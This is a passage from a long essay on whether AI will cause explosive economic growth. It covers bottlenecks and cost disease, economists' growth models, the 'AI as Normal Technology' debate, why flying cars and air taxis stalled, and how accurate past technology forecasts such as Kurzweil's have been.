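On November 29, 2026, Quiggin posted the review yet again, this time applying the test to AI. The price of AI computation was falling steeply and demand was growing fast, but he asked whether demand would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. If superintelligent agents arrived, AI would take over the economy. Otherwise it might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others much as they were, in which case investors would lose most of their money. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible but said nobody could be sure. He had been similarly cautious about Kurzweil in 2005, writing that even a small probability of very rapid growth was worth planning for.

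### Cost disease and bottlenecks

Haircuts illustrate Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. When machines make factory workers more productive, their wages rise. Barbers' wages have to rise too, or barbers would leave for the factories. But a barber still gives the same number of haircuts a day, so haircuts become more expensive compared with factory goods. As long as people keep wanting haircuts, a growing share of their money and of the workforce goes to services like these, and the growth rate of the whole economy moves towards that of its slowest-growing parts.

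The same thing happens inside a single project that has a bottleneck, a necessary step that nobody can speed up. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. Suppose AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, so the project takes 10.9 hours. It is about 9 times faster, and people now spend 92% of the time on the other 10 hours of work. Even infinitely fast AI would only make the project 10 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and a commenter cited it against Kurzweil under Quiggin's first post.

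The formula also works for an economy that needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, but only if workers can switch tasks. The ninefold gain assumes that people whose old jobs now take almost no time move to the slow tasks. If none of them could, output wouldn't rise.

In a magazine-length version of his argument, Jones wrote that a computer on a desk today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about the article, asks what a person in 1970 would have predicted from the increase in computing power alone. Many would surely have expected most workers to become obsolete, but the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links",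 and his standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

Bottlenecks are a serious problem for anyone who infers an economic explosion from faster computers. They limit the total gain, but that gain can still be large. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% in which people check the results would hold back the singularity. By the formula, such an economy could still produce up to 100 times as much as before, which would be a very large change, though not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

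### When the economists' own models explode

Economists have worked out the conditions under which a singularity would happen. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, cite Good, Vinge and Kurzweil and treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. William Nordhaus had already proposed tests of the general idea of a singularity.

In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. The results depend crucially on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is below one, every task is essential, and an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of another. It plays the same role as Quiggin's elasticity, because relative spending on the automated tasks varies as their relative price to the power of one minus the elasticity.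 When the elasticity is below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on machine-made things as those things get cheaper.

Automating another task raises the machines' share of the economy, while making machines cheaper lowers it. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, but the economy grows at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

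The bottleneck formula gives nearly the same result. If machines are extremely fast, output is close to 1/(1 − *s*), so it grows as quickly as the share of work left to people shrinks. If that share falls by 2% a year, output grows by about 2% a year, and if it halves every year, output doubles every year. Growth can therefore be fast despite weak links, as long as machines take them over quickly.

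A true explosion can occur once machines also do all the research. Suppose the stock of ideas, *A*, grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1+*φ*), with *c* and *φ* positive. The growth rate, *cA*^*φ*, then rises as ideas accumulate, and *A* becomes infinite after a time of 1/(*φg*), where *g* is the initial growth rate. Even this mathematical singularity can be a long way off. If *φ* is one half, it takes a century when growth starts at 2% a year and ten years when it starts at 20%.

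If the elasticity of substitution is below one, this explosion requires machines to do every essential task. If it is exactly one, the explosion can happen when they do only half the tasks in production and half in research, given strong enough returns to new ideas. (Jones later marked a mistake in the original proof of this, which the economist Phil Trammell had found and corrected.)

Aghion and colleagues also consider an explosion of intelligence alone. Since making things requires physical work, highly intelligent software might add little to output directly. But if it could find ways to make physical work more productive, output would explode too. They add that the search for new ideas might stay slow even if machines did all of it.

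Two 2026 papers look for bottlenecks inside AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers human labour, data and computing power. If AI researchers need large experiments to test their ideas, for example, then cleverer models won't help much without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that AI also has to become cheaper to run. Otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed, which can't keep progress growing exponentially. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort yields more than enough improvement to double the effort again. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement lead to more than one further improvement.

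### Explosion by 2060, or 2.5% growth in 2075

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti quantify the weak links. They first ask how much automation contributed to past growth. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from then through 2023, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did. The estimate depends on what they call a heroic measurement, in which they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period.

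They then simulated the future. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so that date marks where the model breaks down. In both simulations automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

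These are Quiggin's two futures with dates. The model shows what would follow from each but not which is more likely, because that depends on whether AI can do for hospitals and building sites what chips did for computing. The numbers may also change, according to the cover.

Other economists' estimates differ as widely. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and by less than 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel question some of his data choices and estimate a gain of 0.7 percentage points every year, about ten times as much. Economists can fairly accuse singularity writers of leaving out bottlenecks, but they do not yet agree on a forecast of their own.

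Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, over perhaps thirty years. He also points out that weak links may bring the dangers forward even while they delay the benefits, which means that slow growth is not evidence that AI is safe. If one broken link can stop a whole chain, an AI that is superhuman only at software could do enormous damage by helping someone hack the financial system, as Jones warns in the abstract of the paper behind his slides.

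### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most influential recent case for slow change, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful applications, and both of these from adoption, when people and organisations change what they do. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without having much effect on adoption, which they expect to take decades.

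Safety is one of the things that slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty cases where software was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they would commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complicated models are harder to check. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Regulators such as the American Food and Drug Administration exist largely to catch such errors, which takes time.

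Organisations, by contrast, are slow because they often have to change how they work before they gain much from a new technology. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam with electricity. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Max More made a similar point about office computers in 1998. Flying cars are a more extreme case, since inventors built them but hardly anyone adopted them. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

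Applications can also be slow to develop when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they have to practise on real roads, and their development has taken more than two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds no matter how fast AI methods improve, because the benefits and risks come mainly from how AI is used. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, since their argument had never relied on models being disappointing. By the same reasoning, this year's proofs in mathematics don't refute it.

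Some of their other claims do depend on what AI can do. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect people to stay in charge, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking it. They exclude military AI from their analysis because it needs separate treatment.

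### The replies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, although the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis predictor, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. Because AI can converse and follow instructions much as a junior colleague does, people can start using it without a special installation.

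This is a good answer to the claim that caution will keep AI out of sensitive work, but a weaker one to the example of electricity. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The appointment, the ward and the paperwork stay the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the large gains come only after someone redesigns them.

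The adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they could go through an intelligence explosion before most other businesses had changed at all. That is enough for the first three premises of I. J. Good's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* less than it seems, since they concede that AI methods might improve very fast, and they leave armed forces out of their argument.

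Kokotajlo's group expects superintelligence to remove the remaining obstacles, partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group acknowledges that factories and robots present more barriers, but doesn't consider them insurmountable. Officials may well give way if AI becomes far better than people at persuasion, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't. If they are right, planning permission may still delay projects, however intelligent the AI is.

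The group also disputes the example of self-driving cars. They argue that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real world can't be the reason machines took twenty years. The reason is that today's AI needs so much experience to learn anything, and that may improve. They are probably right about learning, but serious accidents are so rare that it takes a great many miles to show a car is safe, however quickly it learned to drive.

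In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably more right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But oliviahelens attributes slow adoption to institutions and argues that it shows little about the technology, which could still change human life more than any before it. The blogger also questions whether people will stay useful as supervisors. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case in which speed matters, but AI also overtook people at predicting the shapes of proteins, which is not a test of speed.

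Chess players don't answer to a regulator, though, and nobody faces legal penalties when a chess program makes a mistake. A hospital might keep a doctor in charge, even one who no longer improves the decisions, because the law requires someone to be responsible for them. In that case the weak link is a legal requirement, which a legislature could repeal quickly or keep for a very long time.

Another reply is that critics who use the formula usually hold *s* fixed, but AI may take over the bottleneck tasks as well. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster and then does the same for half of what is left, the overall speedup rises from about 9 times to about 17 times. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026),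 a response to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 for this reason, whereas the fastest scenario Jones considered in the talk reached 13%.

AI might also help businesses adapt to it, which electricity could not do. An AI system might draw up the plans for a new factory, retrain the staff and write the software that connects old machines to new ones. If so, the forty-year delay with electricity is a poor guide to AI. But some of that delay came from owners who had no reason to scrap buildings that still worked, and better advice would not have changed their minds.

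Coey (2025) argues that cost disease is compatible with radical change. If AI made excellent legal advice and medical diagnosis almost free, people would be much better off, but these services would shrink as a share of the economy and overall growth might hardly change. This is a good reason not to judge AI by growth figures alone. But cost disease is still an objection to forecasts of growth itself, such as Hanson's prediction of an economy that doubles within weeks, or Kurzweil's of 14% growth a year.

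### What each side would have to show

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to weak links, tasks that can hold back the rest of the economy. A critic who relies on them has to name essential tasks that people can't work around and that machines will remain unable or forbidden to do. Those tasks also have to make up a good part of the work. If cutting hair were the only job machines couldn't do, slow barbers would hardly hold back an economy in which everything else was almost free.

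Better scores on reasoning tests aren't enough to make the believers' case, because AI could master every such test and still leave the physical work and the waiting for approval unchanged. Believers also have to show that machines can take over these steps or make them unnecessary, and how quickly. They need much stronger evidence to forecast that this will happen within two years of superintelligence than that it will happen eventually.

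Drug development is a good test case. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients, four for finding it and eight for trials and approval. An AI that found drugs instantly would only cut the total to eight years. To argue for a much larger speedup, believers would have to show that simulations could replace most of the trials and that regulators would accept them. Economists would have to show why some effects appear only after years in a human body, or why regulators would insist on waiting for them anyway.

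## Why flying cars did not arrive

Inventors had built working flying cars long before people began joking about them. What the flying car objection implies for AI depends on why the cars never spread. Writers who have looked into this variously blame physics, neighbours, lawyers and capitalism.

### Six Aerocars

In 1936 the test pilot James Ray flew an autogyro, an aircraft held up by a free-spinning rotor, and later drove it to the entrance of the Commerce Building in Washington. Robert Fulton's Airphibian of 1946 was a car with removable fabric wings. Fulton built four prototypes before he lost control of his company because certifying the Airphibian as an aircraft was so expensive. American aviation officials approved Molt Taylor's Aerocar, which first flew in 1949, for mass production in 1956, but Taylor built six. A Slovak company's AirCar, with wings that fold away for driving, won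 certification as an aircraft in January 2022, but nobody has yet sold flying cars in significant numbers.

### Power, cost and skill

The designer of a flying car has to choose between wings and rotors. Wings are efficient but need a runway, so the owner still has to drive to an airfield. Rotors can lift a car off a driveway but need a great deal of power.

A hovering machine stays up by pushing air down. If it weighs *F* newtons and its rotors sweep an area *A*, it needs at least √(*F*³/(2*ρA*)) watts, where *ρ* is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre. A one-tonne vehicle whose rotors fit within a car's footprint of ten square metres needs at least 200 kilowatts, while an ordinary car uses roughly 20 on a motorway. With a helicopter rotor ten metres across, the same vehicle needs only about 70 kilowatts, but it no longer fits in a street. Small rotors also have to push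 the air faster, which tends to make them louder. Better engines don't lower the minimum power. Lighter materials do, but a car that has to survive knocks in traffic is hard to make as light as an aircraft.

*Where Is My Flying Car?* (Seliger, 2020), a review of a book with the same title, argues that the best explanation is that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and has catastrophic results when it goes wrong. People already drive badly in two dimensions, and flying adds a third. A flying car that breaks down can't stop at the roadside and comes down on whatever is underneath.

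J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, learned to fly an aeroplane and then a gyroplane to find out how difficult it was. He concluded in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that a substantial fraction of people could manage it. In *Book review*, a mostly favourable assessment on LessWrong, the reviewer doubts that nearly as many people would learn to fly competently as have learned to drive. The reviewer also found sources that put flying small private aircraft at about the same risk as riding a motorcycle.

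For a commuter, the cost is probably decisive. Someone who saves an hour on each of 250 working days, and values an hour at $30, gains time worth $7,500 a year. The total yearly cost of the aircraft, fuel, maintenance, insurance and training would have to exceed that of a car by less than $7,500.

Hall's best reply is that this calculation counts only the trips people already make. According to another review, The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, he cites research finding that people in all societies travel for about an hour a day, whether they walk or drive. If they could go twice as far in that hour, they would have four times the area in which to choose jobs, friends and shops. Cars brought benefits of this kind, and a calculation based on the journeys people made by horse would have missed most of them. But the benefit has to be very large to justify a machine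 that needs ten times the power of a car. Hall thinks it could be, and his answer to whether a flying car would be worth its cost is "at least a qualified yes", given the right designs.

### How many would people put up with?

*Please don't leave the future to tech billionaires*, a column in the magazine ITPro, argues that flying cars will almost certainly never arrive, for reasons that have little to do with technology. The columnist accepts that workable designs exist and that mass production could lower their price, but says that people have to share urban space. Airlines already use the air, police couldn't enforce traffic rules there, and two flying cars that collided would probably land on someone's roof. Society could therefore tolerate flying cars only in small numbers, as the columnist says it already does in the form of helicopters, which mostly carry soldiers and billionaires.

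Hall calculated that the sky over the United States has room for a million small aircraft at once under the present spacing rules. The LessWrong reviewer points out that this assumes they are evenly spread, when many people would want to land near the same offices at nine in the morning. A million is also only one for every 300 American cars, which roughly fits the column's "small numbers". Regulators could allow more by relaxing the spacing, which Hall thinks would be safe because seagulls fly in dense flocks without air traffic control.

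Helicopters are weaker evidence for the column's argument than they seem, because they are rare mainly because they are expensive. Nobody knows how many the public would accept if they were cheap. The columnist is right that futurists seldom asked what the public would accept. A family in 1962 could easily imagine owning a flying car, but probably thought less about living under other people's flying cars.

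### Lawyers, regulators and flat energy use

Hall blames regulation, lawsuits and a culture that turned against the use of energy, and denies that the barriers were technological or economic. His main evidence is a tally of predictions by futurists and science-fiction writers of the 1950s and 1960s. If they had been guessing, their hits and misses should have been scattered at random. Hall found that they were roughly right in most fields and badly wrong about transport and space travel. The more energy a technology needed, the further it fell short of their predictions.

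Hall connects this with what he calls the Henry Adams curve. Energy use per American grew by about 2% a year until the 1970s, then stayed flat at around 10 kilowatts. Had the growth continued, it would now be about 26 kilowatts. *Your Book Review*, an entry in a contest on Scott Alexander's blog, traces Hall's argument further back, to America's failure to switch to nuclear power. Nuclear plants took seven years to build in 1971 and twelve in 1980, and the LessWrong reviewer cites an estimate that the delay roughly doubled their final cost.

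The tally fits Seliger's explanation as well as Hall's. Machines that use a lot of energy also tend to be heavy, fast and dangerous, so the same pattern would appear if physics and cost had stopped them. Energy use may also have stayed flat partly because the machines never arrived, since a country full of flying cars would have burned more fuel. And the curve can't be as regular as Hall describes. He has energy use growing 2% a year from George Washington's presidency to Jimmy Carter's, which would be a fortyfold increase. Americans in 1789 would then have used about a quarter of a kilowatt each, only about twice the energy in their food, but they burned far more than that in firewood alone.

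Hall's case about lawsuits is stronger. By around 1980, liability claims had largely shut down the American small-aircraft industry, and most of the private planes Americans fly now are either forty years old or homemade. The LessWrong reviewer considers lawsuits the industry's biggest problem. But Hall overstates the wider damage. He takes an estimate that the American tort system costs 2% of national output and concludes that the economy would be twice its size without it. The Roots of Progress added a correction from the economist Noah Smith, who pointed out that saving 2% of output is different from growing 2% faster. The saving would make the economy about 2% larger, while doubling it would take two extra percentage points of growth every year for 35 years.

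The dates are also a problem for Hall. In a passage quoted in *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, he says that Americans could have had flying cars in 1950 if not for the Depression and the Second World War. But Taylor had official approval for the Aerocar in 1956, when energy use was still climbing and the wave of lawsuits was more than twenty years away. He never got it into production, even though those conditions should have been ideal. The LessWrong reviewer also noticed this gap and admitted to being confused by it.

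Hall's causes are also mostly American, but flying cars are absent worldwide. China did not have America's lawsuits or its 1960s counterculture, and its energy use per person has grown several times over since the 1970s, but it has no flying cars either. Hall could fairly reply that other countries were too poor for most of that time and that many copied American aviation rules. Even so, power and cost explain the failure in every decade and every country, and they probably account for most of it. Regulation and lawsuits further shrank an industry that was already small. The LessWrong reviewer, whom Hall did persuade, came to think that flying cars should be about as common as motorcycles, which is much less common than they are in *The Jetsons*.

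### Graeber's missing research

The anthropologist David Graeber blamed the people who pay for research. *Of Flying Cars and the Declining Rate of Profit* (Graeber 2012), an essay in The Baffler, opens an argument about capitalism with the disappointment over flying cars. Graeber thought that from the 1970s investment moved away from technologies that might have led to a different kind of society and towards ones that helped employers discipline and control workers. The New Inquiry's *Future legends* summarizes his point: capitalism limits technology as much as it drives it. On this view, companies, and governments that serve them, pay for inventions that strengthen the existing order, and improving people's lives is secondary.

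Graeber also thought that bureaucracy had made research timid. He believed that the way to get surprising discoveries is to give bright people money and leave them alone, and that universities instead make them spend much of their time competing for funding. Hall, whose politics are very different, agrees, and gives the example of nanotechnology, the construction of materials atom by atom. He says that when the Clinton administration offered $500 million for it, researchers in neighbouring fields relabelled their own work as nanotechnology and attacked the original idea until nobody would fund it.

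Graeber's theory may explain why some research never happened, but it doesn't explain the absence of flying cars well. They needed buyers more than discoveries, and the Aerocar had failed to find a manufacturer well before the 1970s. Graeber also applied his theory to teleportation and antigravity shoes, whose absence physics explains much more simply. The theory better explains what investors chose once flying cars had stalled. Money and talent went into computing, as Hall also says, and employers have found many ways to use computers to supervise people.

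### Air taxis in December 2026

The nearest thing to a flying car now is the electric air taxi, or eVTOL (electric vertical take-off and landing) aircraft. It is closer to a quiet helicopter than to the machine in *The Jetsons*, because it doesn't drive on roads and passengers would hire it for trips between fixed landing sites. It does test some of the explanations for why flying cars did not arrive, since electric motors cut noise and fuel costs, and with a professional pilot or a computer flying, millions of people don't need to learn how.

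The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not yet given any air taxi a type certificate, which approves a design for ordinary commercial use. *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), published on December 1 by the aviation news service AIN, reports that nobody bought an air taxi ticket in the United States all year. Uber's air taxi division had expected to start a service in 2023. Joby Aviation bought the division in 2021 and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers then moved their targets to 2025 and 2026.

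AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) explains the latest delay. Joby expects the FAA's pilots to start learning to fly its aircraft by the middle of 2027, and the flight tests that follow usually take six to eighteen months. Even without further delays, a certificate might not come until the end of 2028. Joby could carry paying passengers sooner under a federal pilot programme, once the FAA's pilots have started those tests. Joby flew its aircraft from a hover into forward flight with a pilot on board in April 2025, but its rival Archer had not yet done so with its Midnight aircraft.

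Joby has been much too optimistic about its schedule, but it has made progress, unlike the inventions in the old joke that are always twenty years away. In 2021 its planned launch was three years away, and now it is about one year away.

Some headlines have gone further. Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reported in November that Archer and another company, Beta Technologies, had begun carrying passengers. It summarised a Smart Cities Dive article whose headline also announced passenger flights, but "under strict FAA guidance". In the passage Planetizen quotes, only Beta had started, with flights in Vermont and the north of New York State. Archer's flights, planned at first for Los Angeles, were apparently still to come. Both companies have what the FAA calls a market survey certificate, an experimental approval for showing an aircraft to prospective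 customers. Calvin (2026), in *Beta Wins FAA Approval for Taking Potential Customers on Flights*, described Beta's certificate accurately in October. Archer's covers only take-offs and landings on a runway, so its aircraft can't yet carry anyone as an air taxi would. On another, more useful flight under the federal programme, two of Beta's electric aeroplanes, which also need runways, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore.

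In October 2023, China issued the world's first type certificate for an eVTOL to EHang's EH216-S, a small pilotless aircraft with sixteen rotors. By September 2026 it had made more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). But when the business reporter 吴 visited the site in July, the service, which runs from a park, was still a trial (*商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 2026). People could book flights through an app, but EHang did not have permission to sell tickets to the public. In late June a piloted light aircraft unconnected to EHang had crashed elsewhere in China. EHang's chief executive said that regulators then became more cautious about the whole industry and delayed the approval for Hefei. EHang later withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

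The sales figures give some reason to doubt the chief executive's claim that demand is not the problem. *“飞行汽车”一哥，不好卖了* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 金角财经, reported that EHang had delivered more than 400 of the aircraft since certification, mostly to companies owned by local governments, and sold only four in the first quarter of 2026. Deliveries recovered to 35 in the next quarter. The Chinese case supports the ITPro columnist about public tolerance, since a single unrelated crash delayed the service, but it leaves open whether many private customers would pay.

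### Which explanations would apply to AI

AI companies, like air taxi companies, raise money by promising a transformed future and have missed dates they announced. Both also need to persuade regulators and the public that their products are safe. Someone who has watched the air taxi launch slip from 2023 to 2027 has good reason to add a few years to any company's forecast about its own product.

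The explanation from physics and cost mostly doesn't apply to AI. The minimum power a flying car needs depends on its weight and the size of its rotors, and engineers could have calculated it long before *The Jetsons*. Nobody has found a similar calculation that rules out a machine better than people at AI research. Nature provides some evidence against such a limit, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas no known animal as heavy as a car has ever flown. The flying car is also a questionable example of an unforeseeable failure, because a sceptic in 1962 could have doubted it using only the formula for hovering and the price of fuel.

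Software is also much cheaper to spread. A factory has to build every flying car, and the owner has to store it, maintain it and find somewhere to land. A company that has trained an AI model can run more copies for the cost of the computing, and customers reach it through phones and computers they already own. By the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $2 billion. AI companies have spent enormous sums to earn their revenue, but customers were paying for ChatGPT within months of its release, whereas American air taxi companies have yet to sell a ticket.

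Hall's explanation groups AI with the predictions that came true. The Roots of Progress suggests that computing was the only technological revolution of the past half-century because it was the only one that didn't need more power than 1970s technology could supply. But computing's power needs are growing, and the largest AI data centres now use as much electricity as a city. If AI companies have to wait years for new power stations and grid connections, the delays that Hall describes in nuclear power could slow AI too. Liability could also hold back a country's AI industry, as Hall argues it did small-aircraft makers, if courts made AI developers pay for every serious mistake.

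Graeber's explanation gives believers even more encouragement. If investors prefer technologies that help employers control workers or do without them, they should be eager to fund AI, and they have been. His theory is a reason to doubt that AI will bring everyone a life of leisure, but not that it will become very powerful.

The ITPro columnist's explanation also applies to anything AI does in shared physical space. People living near delivery drones, pavement robots and automated factories can object to them. The same resistance may spread to AI itself if enough people lose their jobs or if an AI system causes a disaster. The reaction to the crash in China suggests that regulators may not distinguish carefully between the system at fault and other AI systems.

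The public can see a flying car from its first flight, and the car is useful only if it can go where other people are. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research before outsiders know the model exists. Public resistance is therefore much less likely to stop AI from improving AI than to slow AI's effects on everyone else.

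## How well believers and sceptics have predicted

People remember the flying car because it failed, but tend to forget that futurists of the 1960s also correctly predicted satellites that broadcast directly to homes. To judge forecasters more fairly, several researchers have gone through whole lists of old forecasts and counted how many came true.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

The most famous list of predictions is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".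 About 45 of the hundred passed.

The results varied a lot by field. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, while two of the four worst-rated items were about putting people into hibernation. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, similarly observed of the book that someone in 1966 who had extended past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. The shortfall in medicines is a problem for J. Storrs Hall's theory that futurists went wrong mainly about technologies that needed a lot of energy, because new medicines need very little. AI belongs to the field with the best record, although "pervasive business use of computers" was a much more modest forecast than a singularity.

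Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, checked whether they meant this by looking at the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which has odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. They must therefore have given the first hundred better odds than that, and only 45 came true. But Muehlhauser adds that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same hundred items, so it is hard to tell whether 45 was a good score.

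Older forecasts did about as well. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts in a technology predicted it no better than anyone else. But people who predicted that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than people who predicted change, which is evidence against the view that futurists' failures make "nothing much will happen" the safer prediction.

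### One book, five scores

Kurzweil has said for years that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct. He repeated the figure to Fortune (2017) and named self-driving cars as a miss. The predictions come from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which also makes predictions for 2019. Other people have scored the book's predictions much lower.

| Who judged | Year predicted | Statements counted | True or mostly true |
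|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in one count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, in another count | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% |

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the count of 108, and Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* gives the count of 147. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, recruited the nine volunteers and reported both groups' results in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at judging his own accuracy. Kurzweil is not unusual in this. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines graded his own firm's 1990s forecasts and called 88% correct or essentially correct.

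Judges disagree on how many predictions the book contains, and the way they divide them changes the score. Suppose a forecast has three parts, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. A judge who scores the parts separately will give the author about 60% on average, while one who requires all three to be right will give about 22%. Dividing a forecast can also reward caution. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half credit even though his forecast of intelligent roads had failed.

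Vague wording also makes predictions hard to judge. Kurzweil often wrote that something would be "common" or "typical", and a reader complained that he seemed to call a thing common as soon as anyone could buy it. Members of Albright's panel largely agreed about satellite broadcasts to the home but not about the vaguer "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. Even with this leniency, Kurzweil did worse than he had for 2009, and about half of the judgements were an outright "false". His highest-rated prediction was that a human underclass would still exist. The volunteers were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which were about virtual reality and failed. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images.

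A score of 24% would still be respectable if the predictions were hard, and many of them were. Good speech recognition and machine translation, for example, arrived only a few years before the deadline, and a reader of Armstrong's results doubted that anyone in 1999 would have predicted them just by extending trends. Kurzweil's most important forecast, human-level AI in 2029, is three years away and looks much better now than most of his forecasts for 2019 did when they fell due. But his record doesn't justify claiming an accuracy of 86%, or using that number to support his date of 2045.

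### Are futurists bad or fine?

The software engineer Dan Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking them himself. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, he graded their old predictions on his own. He gave Kurzweil 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, and found several others too vague to score. For Kurzweil, he graded the same list of predictions that an admirer had cited to support the 86% figure.

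Luu blames a habit of rounding facts up to fit a big idea. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu found that the real gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

Everyone on Wikipedia's list did badly, so Luu added some better forecasters from memory, which he admits may have biased the comparison. One was the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%, largely by taking the other side of rash bets. A perfect score on safe predictions is little evidence of how well someone would do on hard ones.

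Holden Karnofsky came to a more favourable conclusion in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, on his blog Cold Takes. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because he wanted people who had thought carefully about something like AI and who were not famous for having been right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky ranked Asimov first and Heinlein last. Clarke made about as many correct predictions as Asimov, but they were less impressive.

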